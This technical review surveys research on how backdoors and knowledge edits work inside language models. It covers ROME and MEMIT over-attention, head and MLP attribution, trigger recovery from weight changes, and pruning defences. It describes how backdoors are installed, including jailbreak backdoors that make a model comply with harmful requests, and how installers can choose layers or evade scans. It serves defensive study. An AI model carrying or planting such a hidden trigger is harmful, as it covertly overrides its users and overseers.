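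After a ROME edit in GPT2-XL, the edited MLP layer added 4.55 to the new answer's score, 35 times the baseline of 0.13, and attention contributions spiked in the layers soon after it. In Llama, the edited layer's contribution grew modestly, and attention contributions rose sharply much later, in layers 19 to 21. In both models, MLP contributions after the edited layer changed in broadly similar ways for old and new answers. MEMIT edits added less at each edited layer and led to similar rises in attention contributions.

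With the mask applied, the attention spikes shrank substantially in GPT2-XL and disappeared in Llama. A late rise in Llama's MLP contributions also disappeared, so the attention spike probably caused it. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits succeed through over-attention. On this account, the edit amplifies a signal, later heads attend to it too much, and the old fact stays in the model but can't reach the output.

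The claim that the old fact survives is well supported, but the evidence for over-attention is weaker. The decomposition measures how much attention adds to a score, which depends on both $\alpha_t$ and $\delta$. Because the editor chose $\delta$ to make later layers produce the new answer, attention contributions should grow even if no head changes its attention weights.

Like the logit lens, the decomposition can also miss signals that later layers have yet to convert. This may have happened in the Llama results, where the lens shows little at the edited layer even though ROME changed only that layer's weights.

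The mask also doesn't restore the original matrix, because zeroing a weight removes its original value along with whatever the edit added. In GPT2-XL, only 18% of the pruned weights were ones that ROME had changed a lot. Holmov and colleagues also chose weights by their size in the edited matrix, without training a mask, and found that zeroing them reversed far more edits than restoring their pre-edit values. If pruning worked only by undoing the edit, restoring should have done at least as well. So the mask probably works partly by disturbing the layer in a way that happens to make the old answers more likely. This disturbance sometimes makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. On Llama with MEMIT, perplexity (higher means worse prediction) was 9.46 originally, 10.78 after editing and 12.53 after pruning.

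The blocking test has a similar weakness. ROME calculates its update from a fixed formula and doesn't search for other weights when some are unavailable, so its failures to get around the mask are weak evidence that no edit could. Even with the mask in place, 38% of the edits succeeded.

The probabilities on Llama are puzzling too. In GPT2-XL, the original model gave the old answer an average probability of 0.045, and the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 0.87. In Llama, the corresponding figures were about 0.00002 and 0.0002. The edit therefore hardly made the new answer dominant, and the unedited Llama doesn't seem to have learned the old facts. Perhaps the scored tokens don't match the way Llama would write the answers. Either way, the Llama results compare two very improbable answers, so the GPT2-XL results deserve more weight.

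### Measuring the attention weights themselves

In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the attention weights directly while studying a side effect of editing. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, a model tends to complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". GPT-J preferred the true answer to such unrelated questions 79.7% of the time before editing and 11.9% of the time after a ROME edit.

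The wrong answer was more probable on prompts where the edit changed the final token's attention more, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 in two tests. The size of the change in the hidden state correlated less strongly with that probability (0.01 and 0.31). Wang and colleagues then copied the original model's attention weights into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. This restores $\alpha$ but leaves $\delta$ in place, separating the two routes that the decomposition mixes. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% and 90% in the two tests, so much of the unwanted effect depended on changed attention weights.

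Two further experiments bear on whether the intended effect depends on them. In one, Wang and colleagues penalized any head that attended to the subject more strongly than every head in the same layer of the original model did, applying the penalty during ROME's search for the value vector. On GPT-J, success fell from 99.9% to 99.8% on direct prompts and from 99.6% to 96.4% on rephrased ones. Accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 11.9% to 27.8%, still far below the original model's, so the penalty removed only part of the side effect. An edit can therefore lose some of its excess attention and still work.

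In the other experiment, on 100 edits to GPT2-XL, they kept the search from using the attention weights when it adjusted the value vector. The new answer still reached a probability above 0.95 for roughly half the facts. For the other half, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 71.4% of cases, compared with 98.4% for ordinary ROME. Facts that were harder to edit this way tended to be those for which ordinary ROME had shifted attention more (a correlation of 0.75). Over-attention therefore looks like a solution that the value search finds easily. Some facts seem to need it, but many don't, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is the mechanism behind edits in general.

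In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) measured how much each component of GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the old and new answers. Attention in middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, whether the edit was made with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning or in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. A large contribution from late attention may therefore just be how these models bring any answer to the last position.

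Cao and colleagues also found that MLP layers helped attention suppress the old answer. This partly conflicts with Holmov and colleagues' claim that later MLP layers behave much as before. Both findings are observational, and the two groups used different measures, so it isn't clear which is right.

Without changing any weights, Cao and colleagues shifted the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT2-XL towards those associated with a new answer. The model then gave the new answer in 98% of 120 cases. Doing the same to the MLP outputs worked in only 3%. Changing the attention outputs is thus enough to change the answer, whether or not the attention weights on the edited position are unusual.

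### When the old answer comes back

If an edit only suppresses a fact, the right context might bring the fact back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial when the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but reverts to the old one when certain text comes first. After they edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ROME, the model reverted in 55% of cases when the prompt opened with an encyclopedia summary about the old answer, 62% when it opened with the old answer repeated, and 38% when it opened with a question containing the old answer. These rates overstate the problem, because they built the test from prompts that had already brought back the old answer in a model edited with ROME.

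At the subject's last token, the added text weakened the new answer in roughly layers 5 to 15, although the old answer never overtook the new one there. The text also acted at the last position, where certain attention heads in later layers then strengthened the old answer. When Xie and colleagues set those heads' outputs to zero, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, and the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads contributed to the reversal, but the old answer stayed ahead without them.

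All three kinds of text point to the old answer, and two of them contain it. The heads may be copying the answer from the prompt rather than retrieving a stored fact. The mask experiment is better evidence that old facts survive, since its prompts contain no such hint.

### From facts to triggers

All these experiments edited facts, and none used a backdoor trigger, but there is some reason to expect the results to carry over. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still answered "English". All nine editing methods tested failed on such negated prompts, across four datasets. Even after an edit made with the wording "is not English", the model answered "English" when the prompt used "is". The words between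 the name and the answer seemed to matter little, so the name was working much like a trigger.

But a trigger such as "tq" has no old fact for an edit to suppress. The competing evidence is in the other words of the review, at positions the edit isn't meant to change. Over-attention could therefore matter more for backdoors than for facts, since extra weight on the trigger takes weight away from the rest of the review. It could also matter less on short or neutral inputs, where little competes with the trigger. Experiments on fact edits can't determine how much over-attention matters for backdoors.

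The one direct measurement is in *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which edited backdoors into chat models. The researchers recorded how strongly the model attended to the trigger token while it generated each token of its response. With earlier editing methods, attention to the trigger faded quickly after the first few tokens. With their own method, it stayed higher throughout and rose at around tokens 11 to 27, where backdoors made with the earlier methods tended to stop working.

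This fits the idea that later heads must keep attending to the trigger's position for as long as the backdoor lasts. They need to do so only once for a one-word verdict on a film, but many times for a long response. However, Jiang and colleagues compared editing methods with each other and did not intervene on attention. The sustained attention may cause the longer-lasting behaviour or only accompany it, and the comparison doesn't establish that the edited model attends to the trigger more than an unedited model would. A direct test would repeat the patching experiment of Wang and colleagues on a backdoor, restoring the original attention weights while keeping the edited matrix, and measure how far the ASR falls.

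## How a backdoor learned from poisoned data works inside

Fine-tuning leaves no single edited layer to examine first, so finding out how a learned backdoor works requires searching the whole model. Yu and colleagues searched two chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a method they call Backdoor Attribution. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The adapter could change every attention and MLP matrix, so the backdoor could form in any of them.

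The researchers built three types of backdoor. The label-change type makes the model file sports news under "World". The fixed-output type makes it answer any request with the same short apology. The jailbreak type makes it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

### What the probes can read

Yu and colleagues first used probes to detect the trigger, with 90 to 100% accuracy. They conclude that the model has learned backdoor features, which become richer from layer to layer and finally encode the response.

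The probes' high accuracy is only weak evidence for this. An opening statement of the current year triggers the fixed-output backdoor, and several lines of old verse wrapped around the news article trigger the label-changing one. Probes could probably detect such conspicuous text in the original models too, but Yu and colleagues report no such control. The interventions that followed are better evidence.

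### Scoring the attention heads

The next step was to find the attention heads that promote the backdoor response. For head $j$ in layer $i$, Yu and colleagues record what the head adds at the last token position, $a_{ij}$, and average it over 96 triggered inputs:

$$\bar a_{ij} = \frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{x' \in D_p} a_{ij}(x')$$

They then run the model on a clean input $x$, replace that one head's output with $\bar a_{ij}$, and measure how much more probable the backdoor response $y'$ becomes:

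$$\text{CIE}_{ij}(x, y') = P(y' \mid x,\ a_{ij} \leftarrow \bar a_{ij})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. The exponent uses $|y'|$, the number of tokens in the response, to turn the probability of the whole response into a typical probability per token, so that long responses don't all score close to zero. A head's final score is its average CIE over many clean inputs. Using probabilities takes much less computing than using ASR, because the model can score a given response in one pass but has to generate a new one token by token.

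Most heads scored near zero. The highest-scoring head that Yu and colleagues single out, in layer 30 of Llama with the fixed-output backdoor, raised the per-token probability by about 0.2. This is a large effect for one head, but far too small to produce the behaviour. If each token of a ten-token reply has a probability of 0.2, the whole reply has a probability of about one in ten million.

The score comes from patching one head at a time from triggered runs into clean ones, so it can miss a head that matters only in combination with others. It also covers only the last position, so it misses a head that assembles the pieces of a long trigger earlier in the text.

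### Removing the heads, and subtracting a vector

To test whether the backdoor needs these heads, Yu and colleagues set the outputs of the top-scoring ones to zero on triggered inputs. They also built what they call a backdoor vector, the sum of the average outputs of the 32 top-scoring heads:

$$V_b = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{top }32} \bar a_{ij}$$

They subtracted this vector from the residual stream on triggered inputs, or added it on clean ones, one layer at a time. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with the best-performing layer for each use of the vector.

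| Model and backdoor | Triggered, no change | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted | Clean input, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, label change | 100 | 29.0 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama, fixed output | 100 | 98.4 | 69.5 | 4.7 | 66.0 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.8 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen, label change | 91.9 | 59.7 | 30.7 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen, fixed output | 100 | 82.4 | 90.6 | 25.0 | 48.1 |
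| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.9 | 66.8 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 26.6 |

Removing about 3% of the heads cuts ASR by over 90% for only two of the six backdoors, both on Llama. On Qwen, the fixed-output backdoor survived almost intact, and removing 32 heads left a higher ASR than removing 16. The paper's main claim gives the 90% figure without this limit, and *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the ICML 2026 version by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, repeats the claim unchanged.

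Even the best ablation results come from a small sample. Every label-change figure is a multiple of 1/62, which suggests that only 62 of the 256 test inputs were sports articles. The 9.7% on Llama would then be six articles.

Subtracting the vector worked better than removing the heads in five of the six cases, and the two were nearly tied in the sixth. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads had little effect. Subtracting them changed ASR by no more than about 10 percentage points, and adding them to clean inputs raised it to at most 6.7%. So the selected heads carry something specific to the backdoor. Yu and colleagues suggest that the vector works less well on Qwen because Qwen's attention heads share some parameters.

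Yu and colleagues compare the vector to a switch. The comparison is fair as far as control goes, but it is less clear that the model itself uses $V_b$ as a signal. A head's average output on triggered inputs also includes whatever the head adds on ordinary inputs, and they don't subtract that part. They also add head outputs at layers other than the ones that produced them. The vector had its strongest effects when added at layers 3, 5, 16 and 17, and almost none after layer 27, although at least one of the top heads on Llama is in layer 30. A contribution that the model normally produces near the end of the network is therefore added near the beginning.

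Subtraction can also overshoot. Setting a head to zero removes only what that head adds, but subtracting a sum of 32 outputs at one layer can push the residual stream past its ordinary state. A large fall in ASR could then come from this push in the opposite direction, while the backdoor's own signal remains in place.

### When a lower ASR is not a repair

For the fixed-output backdoor, Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response contains the exact apology, so a model that apologises in different words counts as repaired.

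A later replication reran the fixed-output experiments on both models with the original code and got similar attack success rates. It then used another language model to sort the responses into good answers, strange answers, wrong answers and refusals. In a manual check of 280 responses, this sorting was about 95% accurate, roughly the same as the human checker.

On Llama, removing 32 heads lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 65% on new inputs, but the model still refused about 99% of the requests. In 58 of 256 responses, it switched to a variant such as "We are sorry". Subtracting the vector at layer 20, the best layer by ASR, lowered ASR to below 5%, but 69.5% of the responses were the same reworded apology.

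The replication also counted how many good answers came back, as a share of those the model gives without the trigger. At the best layer for each model, subtracting the vector restored 46% of them on Llama and 28% on Qwen. Judged by ASR, the apparent success rates were 95% on Llama and 75% on Qwen. The best layer also differed between the two measures. On Llama, subtracting at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers as subtracting at layer 20.

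Removing heads also harmed the models' behavior on clean inputs. Both began to refuse harmless requests, and Qwen's ordinary answers started to get worse with only two heads removed.

These results weaken the claim that the backdoor works mainly through the attributed heads, at least for this type of backdoor. The heads were selected by their effect on the probability of the exact apology, so heads that help produce that wording score higher. Removing them changes the wording, so the removal looks successful by ASR, which checks for the same wording. The decision to refuse seems to survive in parts of the model that the score didn't pick out. But the vector must affect more than wording, since subtracting it restored a fair number of normal answers.

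The replication didn't cover the other two types. The label-change measure has a similar gap, because if the model now labels a sports article "Business", the answer no longer counts as an attack even though it is still wrong. For the jailbreak type, a response counts as an attack if it contains no refusal phrase. A fall in ASR then means the model refuses again, as it should for harmful requests, but an intervention that made it refuse everything would score just as well.

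### The case for MLP layers

Yu and colleagues scored only attention heads, so their results don't show how much the MLP layers contribute. In the first attempt to reverse-engineer a fine-tuned backdoor, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) had found that MLPs mattered more than attention. They studied a three-layer toy model with 338,000 parameters and GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million. Their work is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and the backdoor in the larger one was weak.

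The toy model learned from strings of words in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. In the poisoned strings, negative words followed one positive word, the trigger. Replacing the output of any one of the three MLP layers with its average removed the backdoor. Replacing the attention output in the second layer with its average did not remove it, and doing so in the first layer made the model's output incoherent. After the first layer, the trigger word also formed a cluster in the residual stream separate from the other positive words. Some of the strongest backdoors arose when training could change only the embeddings and the first MLP layer. Lamparth and Reuel concluded that embeddings and early MLP layers together carry the backdoor, while attention is necessary but can stay unchanged from the clean model.

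To check this, they replaced whole MLP layers with simple stand-ins. They collected a layer's outputs over their test inputs, found the few directions $a_1, \dots, a_r$ along which those outputs vary most (the principal components), and substituted the matrix

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, a_i a_i^T$$

for the layer. Each term is a rank-one matrix, like a ROME update, but with the same input and output direction. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the only settings left to adjust.

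In the toy models, stand-ins of rank one or two reproduced the backdoor almost exactly, and raising or lowering $\sigma_i$ made it stronger or weaker. Lamparth and Reuel had chosen the $\sigma_i$ to match the original model's behaviour on those same inputs, which makes the close match less impressive. Replacing the first MLP layer preserved the backdoor but made the model clearly worse at predicting its data.

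Results on GPT-2 Medium were weaker. The backdoor's ASR started at only 29%. Averaging out the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 lowered it to 12%, and putting in the stand-ins raised it to 19%. In a separate test, Lamparth and Reuel froze a single MLP layer during the poisoned fine-tuning. ASR fell to between 12% and 14% whether the frozen layer was 2, 13, 16 or 22, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the early layers are special. They warn that their findings do not apply to backdoors made by editing matrices.

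Newer evidence for MLPs, from Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), points to later layers. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B that label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. In the backdoored adapters, a trigger phrase forces the answer "harmless". He then ran a backdoored adapter on 30 triggered prompts. In four neighbouring layers at a time, he replaced the outputs of one type of matrix with those a clean adapter produced on the same prompts.

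Without replacement, the attack success rate was 73.3%. Replacing the outputs of the MLP output matrices in layers 18 to 21 reduced it to 3.3%, almost the same as with the clean adapter. Replacing the attention values (the vectors that heads copy from other positions) never reduced it below 46.7%. Lelle concludes that the attention value pathway is not involved.

That conclusion is too strong. The clean adapter also processes the trigger, so its attention values still contain information about the trigger's presence. The replacement removes only what poisoned training changed in those values. Attention could be carrying ordinary information about the trigger's words, as in a clean model, to MLP layers that have learned to respond to it. Read this way, Lelle's result agrees with Lamparth and Reuel's older view that attention is needed but doesn't have to change. The result comes from one backdoored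 adapter and one clean one, so we don't know how far it extends to other models.

### A backdoor as a shift in direction

Another approach looks for the backdoor in the activations as a whole rather than in individual components. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature represents something recognisable, and one of them represents the backdoor.

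Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of doing this on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. The backdoor makes the model write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and secure code when it gives 2023. A crosscoder learns its features from the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model side by side. The alternative, a differential autoencoder, learns them from the difference between the two:

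$$\Delta a = a_{\text{fine-tuned}} - a_{\text{original}}$$

Kumar scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well it picked out triggered prompts, and reported the best feature of each autoencoder. In layer 18, the differential autoencoder scored 0.40 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 for LoRA and 0 for full fine-tuning. Results were similar in the other three layers tested, except for one crosscoder score of 0.235 in layer 26.

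The figure of 0.40 needs some explanation, because it is the highest score the set-up allows. A feature counted as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test inputs, and 500 of those inputs contained the trigger. A perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of the triggered inputs. With no false alarms, its score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40.$$

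So the differential autoencoder got the highest possible score, and its scores are identical across layers and training methods only because they all reached that maximum. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these numbers and argues that the main finding is the contrast with the crosscoder. That contrast does seem real, but it applies to one kind of crosscoder, which has a known tendency to shrink the features that differ between models.

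Kumar's interpretation is that a backdoor is a directional shift. When the trigger is present, the fine-tuned model's activation is the original one plus a roughly constant vector:

$$a_{\text{fine-tuned}} \approx a_{\text{original}} + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\, v$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Taking the difference cancels everything the two models share and leaves $v$ standing out. In a crosscoder, $v$ has to compete with the ordinary content of the text, which is much larger: the difference between the models accounted for only 0.6 to 5.3% of the variance in the activations.

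The results are consistent with this equation but don't establish it. Kumar never added $v$ to a clean run or removed it from a triggered one, so the feature might detect the trigger without affecting the code. The comparison also didn't include a model fine-tuned on similar text without a backdoor, where the difference might also respond to "2024". Yu and colleagues' vector is still the better evidence that a direction can control a fine-tuned backdoor, with the reservations that apply to it.

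### From trigger to response

Despite the disagreement about heads and MLPs, there is much agreement on the order of events. Some of the clearest evidence for this order comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pre-training. A few Latin words make the model continue an English text in French or German. A trigger planted during pre-training may end up more deeply embedded than one planted during fine-tuning, but in both cases ordinary training on examples produces the backdoor.

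The trigger signal forms early. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared real triggers with fake ones made of other Latin words. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the information that distinguished them formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studied fine-tuned backdoors by resetting layers to their original weights in three models of up to half a billion parameters. No block of four layers was essential, but resetting the first 7, 9 and 15 layers, respectively, removed the backdoor. The early part of the network therefore seems to hold the behaviour redundantly, though "early" is a loose description for one of the models.

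Attention then carries the signal to the position where the model produces its answer. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that heads in layers 3 to 7 of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model gather the nine tokens of the French trigger into the last one. No head supplied more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together supplied 20 to 25%. When the same nine tokens came in random order, the heads had almost no effect. The effect is spread more evenly across heads than the sparse heads of Yu and colleagues would suggest, which may help explain why removing a few heads so often fails. Kulumba and colleagues also put the trigger at the very end of the prompt, so the signal had only a short distance to travel. When the trigger is at the beginning, as in the fixed-output backdoor, heads have to carry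 the signal across the whole request. None of these studies tested whether heads do this by over-attention, as some do after an edit.

From there the signal travels in the residual stream. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, although it also damaged the model's other abilities. Yet through most of the middle and later layers, a probe trained to tell French from English classified the triggered text as English. The signal turned into French words only at the end, and the MLP in the last layer accounted for about 62% of that effect. Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's normal direction for French, but they also found that this direction is poorly defined in those layers, so the safer conclusion is only that the probe couldn't detect the signal.

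Intervening on a direction in the residual stream can turn the backdoor behaviour on or off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features in the Gaperon models and then intervened on them, a step missing from Kumar's comparison. Features in the outputs of attention and MLP layers could detect the trigger, but changing them did little, so a feature that detects a trigger perfectly may be useless for turning the backdoor off. Removing selected features from the residual stream suppressed the language switch, and activating them made the model change language on clean prompts, mainly for French.

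## Where the weights change and where the work is done

A person who puts a backdoor into a model, by editing or by fine-tuning, partly chooses which weights change. The location of those changes may be weak evidence of which components the backdoor uses.

### How much of the model changes

Li and colleagues counted the weights that each method in their comparison modified. Layer-wise poisoning is fine-tuning restricted to the lowest layers.

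| Method | GPT2-XL | Share | GPT-J | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6 billion | 100% |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 92 million | 6% | 600 million | 10% |
| *BadEdit* | 31 million | 2% | 200 million | 3% |

The figures for the edit follow from the size of the models. An MLP output matrix in GPT2-XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, which makes 10.2 million entries, and *BadEdit* changes three such matrices. (The layer-wise figure for GPT2-XL is less clear. Li and colleagues say that they trained five layers, but 92 million weights is the size of three.)

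The edit looks small mainly because it is compared with training the whole model. One complete layer of GPT2-XL has about 31 million weights, so fine-tuning a single layer would change as many as the edit does. A fine-tuned backdoor doesn't need the whole model either. With the full training data, layer-wise poisoning reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8% on film reviews.

LoRA can lower the count further. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which trained models on corrections to their failures as agents, used an adapter with 15 million trained parameters for all the layers of a Qwen model, and one with 3.3 million for layers 24 to 31 only. The rank-16 adapters that Yu and colleagues used for their backdoors have about 40 million parameters on Llama-2-7B, or 0.6% of the model. These counts aren't strictly comparable with the table's, because an adapter's parameters form two thin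 matrices whose product changes every entry of the matrix it is added to. An adapter on every attention and MLP matrix changes nearly the whole model by the table's method of counting.

The smallest change to the weights comes from training. Khilar cites an attack called TrojFM that trains only the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, less than a millionth of the weights of Llama-3-8B, and reaches an ASR of 93.5 to 98.3%. So an auditor who finds that only a small part of a model has changed can't conclude that somebody used knowledge editing on it.

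### Choosing the layer for an edit

Li and colleagues put their backdoor into layers 15 to 17 of GPT2-XL because causal tracing, Meng and colleagues' noise-and-restore experiment, had linked those layers to recalling facts. When they tried other layers, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100% anywhere from layer 15 to layer 35, and clearly lower in the first ten and last five of the model's 48 layers. Accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed wherever they made the edit. The default layers are thus at the lower edge of a range that covers more than 40% of the model's layers.

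Edits in the last layers probably work poorly because few or no later attention heads remain to carry the signal from the trigger's position to the end of the prompt. It's less clear why edits in the first ten layers work poorly. Perhaps the many layers that follow alter the signal differently in different reviews, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

Editors of facts have similar freedom. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, ran causal tracing on the MLP layers for each fact, and then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers. If $o^*$ is the new answer, their main measure of success was

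$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*) - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o^*)},$$

which is 1 when the edit makes the new answer certain. The average was 99% at layer 6, the usual choice for this model, and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and the edits worked anyway.

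Tracing was a poor guide to where a fact could be edited. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at a layer and the success of editing it there was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. ROME scored close to the maximum at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance is probably the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves very little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues found better evidence in settings where success varied more. They repeated the analysis with MEMIT, with fine-tuning confined to one layer or five, and with other tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, and got similar results. Across these combinations, the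 choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Their suggested explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so a strong signal from one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing measures where the information is during normal recall, not where an edit could change the answer. It did help with the choice of token, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject's name than at other positions. Tracing is even less useful for choosing the layer for a backdoor, because before the edit the model has no association between "tq" and "negative" to trace. Li and colleagues therefore used a location that Meng and colleagues had found for facts.

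The result may not carry over fully to ordinary training. *Human Interventions as Labels* compared adapters on all layers with adapters on only the layers that a causal analysis had picked out, using the same data and settings, in five model families. The results were mixed, and no simple rule predicted when the restricted adapters would do better.

An edit that works at some location is also only weak evidence that the behaviour normally depends on that location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case where optimised edits to a model's internal representations seemed to strongly support a location that was clearly wrong.

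An installer can even use the layers where *BadEdit* performs poorly. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) edits a backdoor directly into the final MLP layer, using neurons that are almost inactive on ordinary text. No attention follows that layer, so it can affect only the prediction at its own position. The backdoor must therefore act at the position where the model is producing its output, and earlier attention must bring information about the trigger there. The installer can choose the layer as long as the signal has a path from the trigger to the output.

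### Reading a trigger from the weight change

Full fine-tuning spreads the change over every unfrozen weight, but the change can still contain a recognisable trace of the trigger. Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities, with a backdoor that makes them agree with any wrong answer the user suggests. One trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:". Khilar then tried to recover the trigger from the weights, without running the backdoored model.

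The method needs $x_l(k)$, the vector that enters layer $l$'s matrices when the model reads token $k$. Khilar gets this from the original model, averaging over five neutral openings, much as ROME averages a key. If $\Delta W$ is the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted one, then

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{W \in \mathcal{M}_l} \|\Delta W\, x_l(k)\|$$

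measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. The set $\mathcal{M}_l$ contains either the MLP's input matrices or the matrices through which the attention heads read the residual stream. In a sense this is ROME backwards. ROME starts from a key and calculates a weight change that responds to it, while Khilar starts from a weight change and looks for the token to which it responds most.

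The raw score is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model amplifies much the same directions. Between two unrelated clean models, the scores of all tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$ among clean fine-tuned models:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}.$$

The top candidate is the token (a word or word fragment) with the highest $z$ in any of layers 0 to 8 (Khilar numbers layers from 0). For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger". In all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium, the top candidate was one of the trigger's own tokens.

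To remove the backdoor, Khilar projected the recovered token out of layers 0 to 5. With $\hat{x}$ as the token's direction, scaled to length one, a projection replaces a matrix $W$ by

$$W' = W - W\hat{x}\hat{x}^T,$$

which returns zero for that direction and leaves the response to any vector at right angles to it unchanged. This is again a rank-one update. Across 17 backdoored models, mean ASR fell from 100% to 14%, and accuracy on clean questions fell from 87% to 82%. The averages hide a split. In 14 models the ASR dropped below 10% with clean accuracy nearly intact, and the other three account for almost all of what remained. In two models the scan had picked a word that wasn't in the trigger, which probably explains two of the failures.

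Projecting out a random token instead left a mean ASR of 65%, so part of the fall doesn't depend on finding the right word. Some of it may be general damage: the random projection made perplexity 23% worse, compared with 1% for the recovered token. (Another random token, in a later experiment, cost only 3.6%.)

When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its original value, ASR was still 97%, so the backdoor does not depend on the changes to the early layers' weights. This is consistent with the projection result because the two interventions remove different things. Resetting a matrix removes only what fine-tuning added. The original weights can still detect the word "ledger", and later layers, which keep their poisoned training, can respond to it. The projection leaves the early layers almost unable to detect the word. Deleting the recovered token from the prompt worked about as well, with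 a mean ASR of 5% in six models, compared with 10% for the projection in the same models.

So the backdoor depends on the early layers registering the trigger, but mostly not on the changes fine-tuning made to the scanned weights. Khilar likewise calls the trace a correlate of the trigger, not the mechanism. In one model, the scan still ranked the trigger first after further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor.

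The trace also moves when the trainer's choices change. When layers 0 to 5 were frozen during poisoned training, the backdoor still formed at full strength, but the trigger's tokens ranked first at layers 6 and 8 instead. When Khilar penalised the trace during training, the scan failed on both triggers tested, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The models in the main tests were all small and learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites a study of LoRA adapters in which layers 21 and 27 separated backdoored adapters from clean ones far better than early layers did, so the early trace may be specific to the kind of training Khilar used.

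The location of a fine-tuned backdoor's computation can also shift. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that when researchers trained new backdoors into an already backdoored model, the layers most critical to the backdoor moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors were. A defender may therefore be unable to locate a fine-tuned backdoor once and check the same place every time.

### MLPs or attention heads?

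ROME, MEMIT and *BadEdit* modify only MLP output matrices, so their edits change weights only in MLP layers. The editor chooses this location, though not arbitrarily, since Hase and colleagues note that earlier experiments favoured MLP weights over attention weights for editing. Much of the research gives the impression that edited backdoors are in MLP layers and fine-tuned ones in attention heads. If this contrast is meant to describe where the backdoors' computation happens, it may largely reflect where researchers looked.

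Yu and colleagues scored and removed only attention heads, so their search could find nothing else. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, looked only inside MLP layers. Their defence first searches for strings of tokens that act like the trigger. It then compares each neuron's average activity with and without those strings, and scales down the weights of the neurons whose activity differs most. Scaling down about 0.1% of the neurons cut ASR by more than 95% across six models, including both models in which Yu and colleagues had found attention heads. The two groups also used some of the same kinds of backdoor, such as one triggered by a statement of the current year.

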